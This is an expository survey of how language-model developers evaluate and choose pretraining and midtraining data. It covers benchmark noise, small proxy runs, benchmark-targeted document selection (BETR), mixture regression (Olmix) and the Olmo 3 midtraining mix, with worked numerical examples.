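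Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't always make it better. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by signal-to-noise ratio. Using only the 16 best of its 57 subjects gave a higher ratio than using the whole exam and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Many of the noisiest subjects had bad answer keys. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

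### How Ai2 built the Olmo 3 evaluation suite

Ettinger and colleagues applied these ideas when they built OlmoBaseEval, the suite of 43 tasks that guided Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining. They first grouped the tasks, because a developer who adds code to the training data wants to improve coding in general rather than the score on one coding benchmark. They collected about 23,000 scores from 70 outside models and used a clustering algorithm to group benchmarks that ranked the models similarly, assuming that such benchmarks test similar things. They chose the clustering cut-off by hand and moved a few tasks so that each group shared a format. This gave six groups: science multiple choice, other multiple choice, short written answers, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code. Averaging within a group also cancels some of the noise in the individual scores.

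They then checked at what scale each task becomes informative, using models trained with 10^18 to 10^25 FLOPs. Based on the results, they made two versions of the suite. The Easy version scores tasks in bits per byte and is for models of up to about a billion parameters. The Main version uses ordinary scores and is for midtraining and the final pretraining run.

To check for noise, the team evaluated the last 50 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and ten outside models of similar compute. As a result, they replaced 1,000-question samples with full test sets where they could. They dropped BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, because models kept switching between answering mostly yes and mostly no. CruxEval, which asks what a piece of code will output, tests something useful but was noisy enough to dominate the coding average, so they tracked it separately.

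Four more benchmarks were held out until release to expose any overfitting to the rest. In mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's improvement over its predecessor carried over well, with a gain of 8.0 points on the average that guided development and 7.6 on the held-out DeepMind Math. Its standing against Llama 3.1 70B did not carry over. Olmo 3 nearly matched Llama on the development average, 61.9 to 62.0, but scored only 29.6 to Llama's 40.3 on DeepMind Math. Olmo 3 may have matched Llama on the development average partly because its data was chosen with those benchmarks in view, although the different kinds of questions in DeepMind Math could also explain some of the gap.

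### Whether small runs pick the right data for larger models

All of this assumes that the dataset that works best for a small model will also work best for a large one. Few developers test this, because they train the large model only on the dataset that won. DataDecide (Magnusson et al.) tested it with 25 corpora, some of them well-known collections and others variants with different filtering, deduplication or mixing. For each corpus, it trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter and three seeds. It then compared the corpora in pairs, counting the one with the higher average score over three full runs at 1 billion parameters as the true winner.

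Ranking the corpora with models of a single size, 150 million parameters, identified the better corpus in about 80% of the 300 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Since the small model also reads proportionally less text, each run takes only about 2% of the compute of the large one. This accuracy figure counts all wrong choices equally, even when the two corpora are nearly as good as each other, so it doesn't measure how much a developer would lose by choosing wrong.

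Two other results affect how to allocate compute. A partly trained model predicted as well as a fully trained one that had used the same compute, so a developer can stop a test run early. Fitting a curve through several model sizes to extrapolate each corpus's score takes more compute, but none of the eight versions tested did better than ranking the corpora at one size. One corpus often overtook another as models grew, which curves could in principle predict, but the fitted curves were apparently too noisy to do so.

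It is unclear whether the 80% rate holds for larger models or other kinds of test. The largest DataDecide models took about 7 × 10^20 FLOPs to train, and frontier models take thousands of times more. The tests were ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and the rate varied widely among them. Results on ARC Easy were predictable from tiny models, while results on BoolQ were hardly predictable until the models were nearly the target size.

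Comparing datasets in small runs with the same training settings can pick the wrong dataset. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers tune the settings of a large run to the data they have chosen, so the comparison should find which dataset is best after tuning. In one of the paper's tests, the web corpus DCLM beat a more strictly deduplicated version of itself at one learning rate and lost to it at a slightly higher one.

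Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate η, which changes the loss on a validation text by approximately:

−η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

Here g is the gradient on the training data, g_val is the gradient on the validation text, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how well the data pushes the model in the desired direction. The second depends on how the step interacts with the curvature, and it can reverse the ranking when η is large because it grows with η², while the first term grows only with η.

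Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this in more than 20,000 training runs on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and tuned larger models was below 0.75. At the lower rates, it was above 0.92 for all three small models.

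With a tiny learning rate, however, the ranking mostly reflects how similar the training data is to the validation text. The main validation text came from The Pile, as did ten of the 23 datasets, which may have made the datasets easier to rank. It is somewhat reassuring that rankings on most of the ordinary benchmarks also improved. The larger models again had at most a billion parameters, and all the runs were pretraining from scratch, so the low rate is untested for short midtraining runs such as microanneals. Developers can still test close candidates at two or three learning rates and treat the result as a tie if the winner changes.

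### From base-model scores to the finished assistant

A correct prediction about a base model may not be what the developer needs, because users get the post-trained model. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) looked for base-model scores that predict performance after post-training. They used a 2.5-billion-parameter model built at Meta to run on phones. They took a checkpoint every 50,000 steps of pretraining, gave each one the same post-training, and scored it on BFCL, a test of whether a model calls software tools correctly.

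They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, to predict the BFCL score from the base checkpoint's 20 benchmark scores and its "sampling lift". Sampling lift is Pass@16 minus Pass@1, which shows how many problems the model can solve but usually doesn't. They fitted the formula on checkpoints from before step 500,000, and its forecasts tracked the measured scores of later ones. The forecasts were more useful than the benchmark average, which could keep rising after the post-trained score had stalled.

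Four coding benchmarks carried 37.7% of the total weight, more than any other category, but this doesn't show that more code in pretraining makes a model better with tools. Zhao and colleagues call the weights predictive associations, not causal effects, and there are good reasons to agree. A single run has only about nine checkpoints before step 500,000, fewer than the number of inputs to the regression. Most scores also rise together during training, so the regression has little basis for separating their effects. To find out whether code helps, a developer would have to train one model with more code and a control without the extra code, then give both the same post-training. The team used the formula to decide when a long pretraining run had stopped producing worthwhile gains, and that use doesn't require the weights to be causal.

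### Predicting a dataset's value without training on it

Scoring the dataset itself, without a test run, would take even less compute. Liang and colleagues tested 18 metrics for doing this in six subject areas. For each area, they fine-tuned three base models on each of 8 to 14 public datasets, then checked how well each metric's scores correlated with the results.

The paper's own metric did best overall. It uses an embedding model to convert 5,000 examples from the candidate dataset into vectors, does the same for a trusted reference dataset in the same subject, and measures the distance between the two sets of vectors. Datasets closer to the reference should be more useful. The metric's average correlation with results after training was 0.86 in mathematics, 0.77 in medicine and 0.72 in science, but no higher than 0.36 in finance and law. Many of the established quality scores did well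 in one or two subjects and badly in others. For some, the correlation changed sign between subjects, so using them to choose data would sometimes have meant choosing the worse data.

The strong correlations come from very few datasets. The medical pool had eight, one medical and seven general, so a metric could do well largely by distinguishing the medical dataset from the rest. A correlation of 0.77 from eight points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.96. Liang and colleagues attribute the weak results in finance and law partly to pools with just one dataset on the subject, but the medical pool had the same make-up.

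The metric may help a developer discard data that is off the subject. It is less suited to choosing among five sets of discount problems, since all five would be close to any sensible reference. That choice still takes a training run with a control.

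## Selecting and weighting documents from an existing pool

Web crawls supply most pretraining text, and they contain far more text than developers want. *Recycling the Web* (2025) notes that curation sometimes discards up to 99% of the text collected. A developer who wants to strengthen a skill may therefore find useful documents already in the pool. The developer then selects documents and sets the data mixture, which is the proportion of training data that comes from each source.

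Selection always has a target, even when nobody states it. DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus that is a common baseline for later methods, was selected with a classifier that favours documents resembling either answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five or OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions and responses. Its developers chose those two sources by trying candidates and comparing benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues at Apple, 2025) makes the target explicit. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), starts from the benchmark questions themselves.

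### Ranking documents against benchmark questions

BETR works as follows.

1. Take equal numbers of training questions from each target benchmark and join each question to its answer. An embedding model turns each one into a vector. With ten benchmarks, this gave more than 14,000 vectors.
2. Embed a random sample of 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the pool.
3. For each benchmark question, rank all the sampled documents by similarity.
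4. Score each document by its best rank for any question.
5. Train a classifier to tell the top 10% of the sample from the rest. BETR uses fastText, a very fast classifier that looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words.
6. Run the classifier over the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of the pool's tokens.

Suppose the targets are the discount problem from earlier and a question about which gas plants absorb, and the sample holds three documents.

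| Document | Similarity to the discount problem | Similarity to the plant question | Best rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guide to working out original prices | 0.55 (rank 1) | 0.12 (rank 3) | 1 |
| A page on photosynthesis | 0.10 (rank 3) | 0.58 (rank 1) | 1 |
| A page of general study tips | 0.35 (rank 2) | 0.34 (rank 2) | 2 |

BETR ranks the guide and the photosynthesis page above the study tips. If it averaged the similarities instead, the study tips would rank slightly ahead of both, although they help with neither question.

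The same pattern held at full size, when Mizrahi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens. Scoring documents by their best match gave an average of 62.2 across the ten target benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for scoring by average relevance and 59.5 for merging each benchmark's questions into a single average vector. These gaps are much larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs on one dataset, which was 0.24.

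To score in the top 10%, a document has to rank in the top 0.002% for at least one question, which is roughly the top 200 of 10 million. Even these documents have a similarity of only about 0.5 to that question, because web pages rarely look like exam questions.

A filter's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the data it selects. A classifier trained without the ranking step to separate benchmark questions from web pages was right 99.5% of the time, but training on the data it selected gave a score of only 59.7. Benchmark questions are so easy to tell from web pages that the classifier can succeed without learning anything about which web pages are useful. A larger classifier built from a language model reproduced BETR's labels more accurately than fastText did (82.4% to 75.4%), yet the data it selected was slightly worse, and nobody has explained why. Given these results, a developer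 should judge a filter by training on the data it selects.

The gain does not seem to come from leaked answers. Mizrahi and colleagues targeted only the benchmarks' training questions. They also removed passages that overlapped with the test questions, but only from one of their two pools. Leaving those passages in changed the average by 0.2 points, and targeting the test questions changed it by 0.1 points.

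### What targeting gains and what it costs

The main comparison covered more than 500 models and used two pools of documents. DCLM-RefinedWeb has 24 trillion tokens of lightly filtered web text. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion that a language model rephrased. For each selection method, the researchers trained 53 models of different sizes and fitted curves that predict accuracy from compute, over a range of 10^19 to 10^22 FLOPs.

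BETR's compute multiplier was 2.1x over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7x over unfiltered data. The 2.1x combines 1.8x on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 2.5x on Nemotron-CC. The multiplier varied even more between benchmarks. On Nemotron-CC, it was 10.4x over unfiltered data for ARC Easy, which tests school science, but only 1.8x for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the relevant material is concentrated in particular documents, as school science is. Pronouns appear throughout the pool, so selecting particular documents helps less.

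All those figures come from selecting data for the same ten benchmarks used to measure the result. The researchers also used BETR to select data for 39 other benchmarks, and scored every model on both sets. The table gives average scores for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Selection | Ten benchmarks, RefinedWeb | 39 others, RefinedWeb | Ten benchmarks, Nemotron-CC | 39 others, Nemotron-CC |
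|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

Filtering RefinedWeb to target the ten standard benchmarks raised scores on them by 3.2 points but left the average on the other 39 unchanged. Among those 39, reading comprehension and world knowledge improved a little, while symbolic problem solving, which includes mathematics and logic puzzles, fell from 22.5 to 20.8. The filter removed text that the model needed for other tasks, even though the ten benchmarks appear to cover a wide range of abilities.

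Targeting all 39 benchmarks generalised better. The resulting models matched or slightly beat models trained on the DCLM-Baseline classifier's selection on ten benchmarks not used in the selection. Variety in the targets seems to matter, since held-out scores improved little between one target benchmark and five, then rose steadily as more were added. However, on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, a model trained on this selection needed about twice as much compute as one trained on unfiltered text to reach the same score.

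The 39 benchmarks come from the DCLM project's own evaluation suite, so the project's developers had probably tuned the DCLM-Baseline classifier against some of them. This makes the classifier's near tie on those benchmarks less surprising.

Narrowing the set of target benchmarks can slightly raise scores on the remaining targets while greatly lowering scores on others. A model trained on data targeting HellaSwag alone scored 61.5 on HellaSwag and 28.7 on MMLU, not far above guessing. When all ten benchmarks were targets, the scores were 59.9 and 48.9. So the target set should include every skill the developer needs to preserve, but it must also omit some benchmarks for use as held-out evaluations.

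These filters don't seem to be converging on a single body of "good" text. DCLM-Baseline and the version of BETR aimed at the 39 benchmarks shared only 32% of their documents, yet they produced models with nearly identical average scores. The two versions of BETR shared more, 47%, but their models had clearly different strengths.

A compute multiplier also doesn't show whether selection raises the best score a model can reach or only gets it there sooner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, argue that this depends more on the task than on the selection method. If the baseline's training text and the target call for the same predictions, selection can speed up training but can't improve the endpoint. They propose checking for this before any curation by training on the uncurated data and comparing the model's loss on that data with its loss on the target.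 If there is hardly any gap, a better filter will save compute but won't raise the best score the model can reach.

### How strict the filter should be

Keeping 10% was a convention that made the comparisons fair. Mizrahi and colleagues then tried keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, and found that the best choice loosened as compute grew. They fitted the best percentage F to training compute C in FLOPs:

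F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

For DCLM-RefinedWeb, the corresponding fit was 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14. The two formulas give these values.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Best share of Nemotron-CC | Best share of RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^21 | 7% | 5% |
| 10^23 (extrapolated) | 22% | 10% |

They interpret this to mean that a small model learns most from the text closest to the target, while a larger model can also learn something from noisier text and benefits from its variety.

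The paper's summary gives the best filter as the top 3% at 10^20 FLOPs and the top 30% at 10^23, rounded to the nearest filters the researchers tried. The 30% figure is an extrapolation, because the models behind the fit stop at 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, about a seventeenth of 10^23. The other pool's curve gives 10% at 10^23. The curves also assume that developers enlarge the model and the training text together. When Mizrahi and colleagues held the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only added text, the best filter moved from 3% to 10% but did not reach 30% at any point below 10^24 FLOPs. Developers often train a fairly small model on a lot of text because it is cheaper to run, and the fixed-size result describes their situation better.

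There is good evidence, within the range tested, that filters should loosen with scale. The 30% figure is not well supported, and a developer planning a run of 10^23 FLOPs could reasonably choose anything from 10% upwards.

In practice, the supply of text may determine how selective a filter can be. The scaling curves don't account for limited data, but the top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens. A production run of 15 trillion tokens using only this text would have to go through it about 24 times.

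### Selecting by neuron activity

BETR measures similarity with an embedding model, which can reflect a text's topic or style more than the skill it exercises. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) instead compares the neurons that contribute most when an existing language model, such as Qwen3-1.7B, processes each text. For every layer, it lists the 0.3% of neurons that contribute most to the layer's output, where a neuron is one column of a weight matrix. The similarity of two texts is the share of listed neurons they have in common. The method keeps the documents that are closest, on average, to the target questions.

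The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens selected from a pool of 150 billion. They evaluated on six benchmarks, first training a separate model to target each one, then a single model to target all six.

| Average score | Separate model for each target | One model for all six |
|---|---|---|
| BETR | 48.8 | 44.4 |
| Neuron activity | 49.8 | 48.5 |

Random selection scored 44.9, and FineWeb-Edu, a classifier that rates documents by educational value without targeting any benchmark, scored 47.4. With a separate model for each target, the neuron method leads BETR by one point at one small scale, which is weak evidence that it is better. In the other column, BETR surprisingly does worse than random selection, although targeting ten benchmarks together worked very well in the Apple experiments.

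The two studies combined their targets differently. In the neuron study, the researchers selected a sixth of the data for each benchmark separately, then merged the shares without removing duplicates. BETR as originally described scores every document against all the questions at once. The merging rule may explain part of BETR's collapse, though the neuron method did not collapse under the same rule.

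These methods also differ in how much compute they need. BETR embeds 10 million documents and uses fastText for the rest, while the neuron method passes every candidate through a language model. At about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, reading 150 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes around 5 × 10^20 FLOPs, more than twice the compute used to train the 1.2-billion-parameter model on the selected data. A developer could spread that compute over many targets or larger training runs, but for a single small model it would be better spent on training.

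When the researchers switched off the neurons the method identified, 0.12% of the total, the model's average score dropped from 60.6 to 37.1. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the score by 0.2 points. This shows that the model relies on the identified neurons, but only the training comparison provides evidence on whether text that activates them is good training text for another model.

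### Rewriting instead of discarding

A filter discards a badly written page even if its contents are useful. A language model can rewrite the page instead. *Recycling the Web* argues for rewriting because text is scarce. It cites a forecast that developers will exhaust the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, and points out that curation discards most of that text. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to text that developers avoid because training on it risks exposing private information, such as the large amount of user-generated content that never appears in public indexes. They propose having a generative model transform such a dataset to remove the undesirable content and keep the rest usable.

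Researchers can use Nemotron-CC to study the effect of rewriting because it contains both original and rewritten pages. Its makers sorted documents by quality, then had a model rephrase the lowest tier once and the highest tier in five styles, including question-and-answer pairs. Mizrahi and colleagues trained separate 7-billion-parameter models on each part.

| Training text | Average of ten benchmarks | MMLU | LAMBADA |
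|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages only | 55.6 | 28.8 | 67.2 |
| Rewritten pages only | 60.6 | 55.4 | 62.8 |
| Both | 59.5 | 50.7 | 65.9 |

The model trained on rewritten text scores 5 points higher than the one trained on original pages, but more than half of that gain comes from MMLU, where the original-page model still scored close to chance. Question-and-answer text in the rewritten data may have taught the model to handle multiple-choice questions sooner. The rewritten text did worse on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage from a novel, perhaps because rephrasing removes the kind of prose the test uses.

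The comparison also mixes the effects of rewriting and selection. The best pages were rewritten five times and the worst once, so the rewritten data is weighted heavily towards pages that were already good. To isolate the effect of rewriting, a developer would have to train one model on a set of discarded pages and another on rewrites of those pages.

### From keeping documents to weighting them

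A filter gives each document a weight of one or zero, but real mixtures use more graded weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) fully documents the mixture for a model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones. The shares of the pool in this table are calculated from the report's token counts.

| Category | Share of the pool | Share of training | Average times read |
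|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 40.2% | 35.0% | 1.51 |
| Code | 26.6% | 35.5% | 2.32 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 19.6% | 23.9% | 2.11 |
| Multilingual web | 12.2% | 5.0% | 0.71 |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.77 |

Beam's developers gave code a third more weight than its size would give it, and multilingual text less than half the weight its size would give it. Developers can choose five such weights by hand, but they now often divide their data into dozens or hundreds of groups, called domains, which may be whole sources, topics within a web crawl or programming languages. With that many, they need a way to estimate the effect of each weight.

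Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method that Ai2 developed for pretraining Olmo 3.

1. Draw a set of random mixtures, centred on the domains' natural proportions. For m domains, draw at least 3(m + 1).
2. Train a proxy model on each mixture. These models have 30 million parameters and read 3 billion tokens. Together they form the "swarm".
3. Score every proxy model on every task in bits per byte.
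4. For each task, fit a regression that predicts the score from the mixture.
5. Find the mixture with the lowest average predicted score that doesn't repeat any domain too often.

With 24 web topics, the rule in step 1 gives 75 proxy models. Training them all takes about 7% of the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, the size of run that Chen and colleagues used to check the results. The 7% figure uses the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token.

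### The regression, with two sources

For task i, the regression is:

loss_i(p) = c_i + exp(A_i1 p_1 + A_i2 p_2 + … + A_im p_m)

Here p_j is domain j's share of the mixture, and the shares add up to 1. The constant c_i is the loss no mixture can remove. A more negative A_ij means domain j helps more with task i. Each task has m + 1 unknowns, so fitting it takes at least m + 1 runs. The recommended number is three times that because the measurements are noisy.

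Take two domains, web text and code, and two tasks. Suppose the fits come out as:

coding loss = 0.3 + exp(−0.5 × web − 2.5 × code)

trivia loss = 0.5 + exp(−1.0 × web + 0 × code)

Code helps a lot with the coding task and does nothing for trivia, which suffers when code displaces web text.

| Share of code | Coding loss | Trivia loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.797 | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| 20% | 0.707 | 0.949 | 0.828 |
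| 40% | 0.573 | 1.049 | 0.811 |
| 60% | 0.483 | 1.170 | 0.827 |

The average is lowest at about 40% code. Now suppose the final run will use 1 trillion tokens and the developer has only 50 billion tokens of code. At 40%, the model would read all the code eight times. Earlier research on scarce data found that up to four readings cost almost nothing compared with fresh text, and more than that brings diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues therefore add a limit for every domain:

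p_j ≤ k × N_j / R

where N_j is the number of tokens available, R is the length of the run and k is the number of readings allowed. With k = 4, code can have at most 20% of the mixture. The predicted average rises from 0.811 to 0.828, which is the price of the shortage. It also gives the developer an estimate of what collecting more code would be worth.

### Which details of the method matter

Published mixing methods contradict one another on nearly every setting, so Chen and colleagues varied the settings one at a time. They judged each setting by training billion-parameter models on the mixture it produced and averaging the models' bits per byte over 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering.

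Proxy models can be very small, within limits. Rankings of mixtures by 30-million-parameter proxies had a correlation of 0.896 with rankings by billion-parameter models, compared with 0.73 for 1-million-parameter proxies. An earlier method, RegMix, had recommended 1 million parameters, but Chen and colleagues inspected its public code and found that its models had closer to 15 million.

Teams disagreed over which regression to use largely because they had trained different numbers of proxy models. Methods based on decision trees needed more than 118 runs to fit well with 24 domains. The exponential formula above performed best from about 75 runs onward. Fitting it separately to each task and averaging the predictions gave a final loss of 0.765, compared with 0.774 for a single regression fitted to the average across tasks.

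It is useful to train the swarm of small proxy models even on mixtures that would repeat too much data in the full run, and to apply the limit on repetition only when searching for the best mixture. When the researchers did this, the final loss was 0.765. When they also restricted the swarm to permitted mixtures, the loss rose to 0.786, probably because the regression had fewer kinds of mixture to learn from.

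The last finding is a general warning about optimising a prediction. An exact solver found the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, as it should. But the billion-parameter models did better on a mixture with a worse prediction, which the solver found after the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the natural proportions:

average predicted loss + 0.05 × D_KL(p ‖ p₀)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the mixture p is from the natural mixture p₀. The regression's error varies across mixtures, and a search for the lowest prediction tends to select a mixture whose prediction is too low. The penalty keeps the chosen mixture closer to those the swarm covered.

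### Repeating the best documents

A domain's weight sets how many tokens it contributes but not which ones. Suppose a topic holds 100 billion tokens in five quality bands of 20 billion each, and the mixture calls for 100 billion tokens. The developer could read everything once. A strict filter would keep the top two bands and read them two and a half times. Between the two lies a graded schedule:

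| Quality band | Times read | Tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.5 | 50 billion |
| Second | 1.5 | 30 billion |
| Third | 0.75 | 15 billion |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 5 billion |
| Worst | 0 | 0 |

Ettinger and colleagues call this quality-aware upsampling. It repeats mainly the documents where repetition is most likely to help, and it keeps some of the variety that a strict filter removes.

The schedule can also be based on small training runs instead of a developer's judgement. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open Marin project divided its data into 40 topics with five quality bands each, and treated each of the resulting 200 buckets as a domain. The project then used just over 1,000 small training runs, well above the 603 given by the Olmix rule, to fit a regression from the buckets' weights to benchmark performance. Held thinks some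 documents are worth repeating many times, while lower-quality ones remain useful because much of what a model encounters in the world is messy. Including quality bands in the regression let the project measure how far that is true instead of fixing a cut-off in advance.

When weighting repeats documents, duplicates need to be removed first, because a page that occurs ten times in the pool and gets a weight of four will appear forty times in training. Marin's pipeline removed 2.33 billion of its 18.71 billion documents as duplicates before weighting the rest.

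### When the data keeps changing

Datasets arrive late, get revised or turn out to be useless, and each change makes the old mixture obsolete. Running a new swarm after each change takes a lot of compute. For example, Ettinger and colleagues finished processing their PDF documents long after their other sources and didn't want to start again.

Their solution is to freeze the relative proportions of the sources that haven't changed and treat those sources as one domain. They call this conditional mixing, and Chen and colleagues call it mixture reuse. Suppose the current mixture is 25% encyclopedias, 25% papers and 50% web text, and the developer wants to add code. The developer runs a small swarm of proxy models over two domains, the old mixture and the code. If the best split is 40% old mixture and 60% code, the new mixture is 10% encyclopedias, 10% papers, 20% web text and 60% code. This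 takes fewer proxy models because the developer has to set only two weights instead of four.

The Olmo 3 team first set the proportions of web topics, programming languages and whole sources. They then kept those proportions fixed while setting the mix of topics within the PDF collection, which was added late.

Chen and colleagues tested the shortcut on a sequence of five updates that began with 24 web topics and ended with 64 domains. They measured how much each method improved average bits per byte compared with a mixture in natural proportions.

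| Method | Proxy models trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| New swarm after every update | 832 | 12.2% |
| Freeze everything unchanged | 216 | 11.6% |
| Freeze most of it | 272 | 12.0% |

The full reuse method needed 74% fewer runs and kept 95% of the gain. The saving is smaller when compared with new swarms that used only about a third as many proxy models, which still achieved a 10.8% gain. Nearly all the benefit comes from choosing a mixture at all instead of using the natural one. The best mixture reached the natural mixture's final score in about a third of the training steps.

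Freezing works poorly when new and old data help with the same tasks. After a large code dataset is added, web pages about software development become less valuable, but a developer using a frozen mixture can't reduce their weight without reducing every other web topic too. The "freeze most of it" version did better because it recomputed the weight of that one web topic when the code was added. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss from freezing, proportional to the overlap in what the two groups of data help with multiplied by how far the old proportions are from the best ones. A developer can usually guess which domains overlap from their names.

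### The tasks that lose

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report a mean improvement of 0.056 bits per byte from mixing, with 13 of 54 tasks getting worse. These regressions come from minimising an average, which can improve while individual tasks get worse, and not from noise that a larger swarm would remove. In the two-source example, the trivia loss rose at every step towards the best mixture.

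The average also depends on how the developer counts tasks. Chen and colleagues counted subsets of MMLU and of the coding benchmarks as separate tasks, which gives a benchmark with many parts more influence over the mixture than a benchmark with one. Zhao and colleagues avoided this for MobileLLM-R2, the model built to run on phones, by averaging benchmark scores within each category of capability and then across categories, so that ten coding tests counted no more than two science tests. They used these averages to rank candidate mixtures of 194 sources, which they had generated from simulated runs that chose samples by influence, an estimate of how much training on a text helps with a target. Their ranking also took into account sampling lift, the gap between what a model solves when given many attempts and what it solves in one.

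Developers who can't accept worse performance on a particular task can prevent it more directly in the Olmix setup. Each task has its own regression, so they can require its predicted loss to stay below a chosen level while the solver minimises the average predicted loss on the other tasks. In the two-source example, capping the trivia loss at 0.93 would limit code to about 16% of the mixture, which is lower than the limit imposed by scarcity.

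## Writing new data for a skill and testing it: the Olmo 3 midtraining mix

Reweighting a data pool does little to improve a skill that the pool hardly covers, so the developer has to write new data, usually with another language model. Midtraining is a good stage to add this data because a small dataset makes up a larger share of the run than it would in pretraining. A billion tokens of new mathematics problems is 1% of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining run, compared with about 0.02% of its pretraining data.

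Ettinger and colleagues describe Olmo 3's midtraining from the first candidate datasets to the finished mix. In the 7-billion-parameter model, midtraining raised the average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8, coding from 19.8 to 31.9, and MMLU from 62.3 to 66.9. Language models wrote or rewrote more than half of the mix.

| Kind of data | Share of the mix | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.5% | Mostly the top tenth of the web pool by quality |
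| Code | 20.0% | Half GitHub code, half rewritten Python |
| Mathematics | 19.2% | Synthetic problems and rewritten web pages |
| Questions and answers | 13.9% | Questions written from Reddit, Wikipedia and web pages |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% | Step-by-step thinking that leads to an answer |
| Instructions | 6.1% | Requests and responses |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0% | The best of the pretraining PDFs |

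### Testing one dataset at a time

The team tested candidate datasets with microanneals. Annealing a model means training it while lowering the learning rate to zero, as in a full midtraining run.

1. Take 5 billion tokens of the candidate dataset and add 5 billion tokens of web text.
2. Anneal a pretrained checkpoint on these 10 billion tokens.
3. Anneal a second copy of the checkpoint on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.
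4. Compare the two copies on the evaluation suite.

Each run used a tenth of the tokens of full midtraining, or fewer for small datasets, so people working on mathematics, code and question answering could test their ideas in parallel.

The method comes from the previous generation of the model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports 19 microanneals that used 130 billion tokens in total. One tested TinyGSM, a public set of 11 million synthetic word problems with answers in Python. The starting checkpoint scored 28.5% on 200 questions from GSM8K, and training on the Python version lowered the score to 25.0%. The team then had a language model rewrite the code as explanations in ordinary English, and a checkpoint trained on those scored 65.5%. With 200 questions, the fall to 25.0% could easily be chance, but the gap between the Python and English versions is too large for that. The English run also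 used about twice as many tokens, but that probably explains little of the gap. The underlying problems were the same in both versions, so reading the dataset would not have revealed this effect.

The OLMo 2 team measured gains against the checkpoint from before the run. Olmo 3 still does this for mathematics, but it measures question-answering gains against the web-only control, and gains from some of the reasoning data against a run on mathematics and code. Because the baselines differ, the gains for different kinds of data shouldn't be ranked together.

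The missing control probably matters little for mathematics. When the OLMo 2 team annealed a checkpoint on 50 billion tokens of its ordinary pretraining mix, MMLU rose by 2.0 points, but the score on the GSM8K sample fell from 28.5 to 27.0. Annealing alone evidently doesn't teach a model to solve word problems. The gains from the question-answering datasets were only two or three points, and would have meant very little without a control.

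### How the team made the mathematics data

The team considered 25 mathematics sources, ran 80 microanneals on them, and kept five, four of which were newly written. At the standard length, 80 microanneals would use as many tokens as eight full midtraining runs.

TinyMATH targets the MATH benchmark. For each of the 7,500 problems in the benchmark's training set, a language model wrote 100 similar ones. It then solved each new problem in Python, and a further step turned the solutions into two kinds of conversational English. The coat problem from earlier sections can illustrate these steps, though it is easier than anything in MATH.

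| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting problem | A coat costs £80 after 20% off. What did it cost before? |
| New problem | A kettle costs £54 after 10% off. What did it cost before? |
| Python solution | A short program that divides 54 by 0.9 and returns 60 |
| Conversation | One student wants to add 10% to £54. Another points out that the shop took the 10% off the original price, so they divide instead |

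The result was 241 million tokens of Python and 899 million of conversation. A microanneal on all of this data, mixed with an equal amount of web text, raised the MATH score by 13.2 points and the GSM8K score by 13.9.

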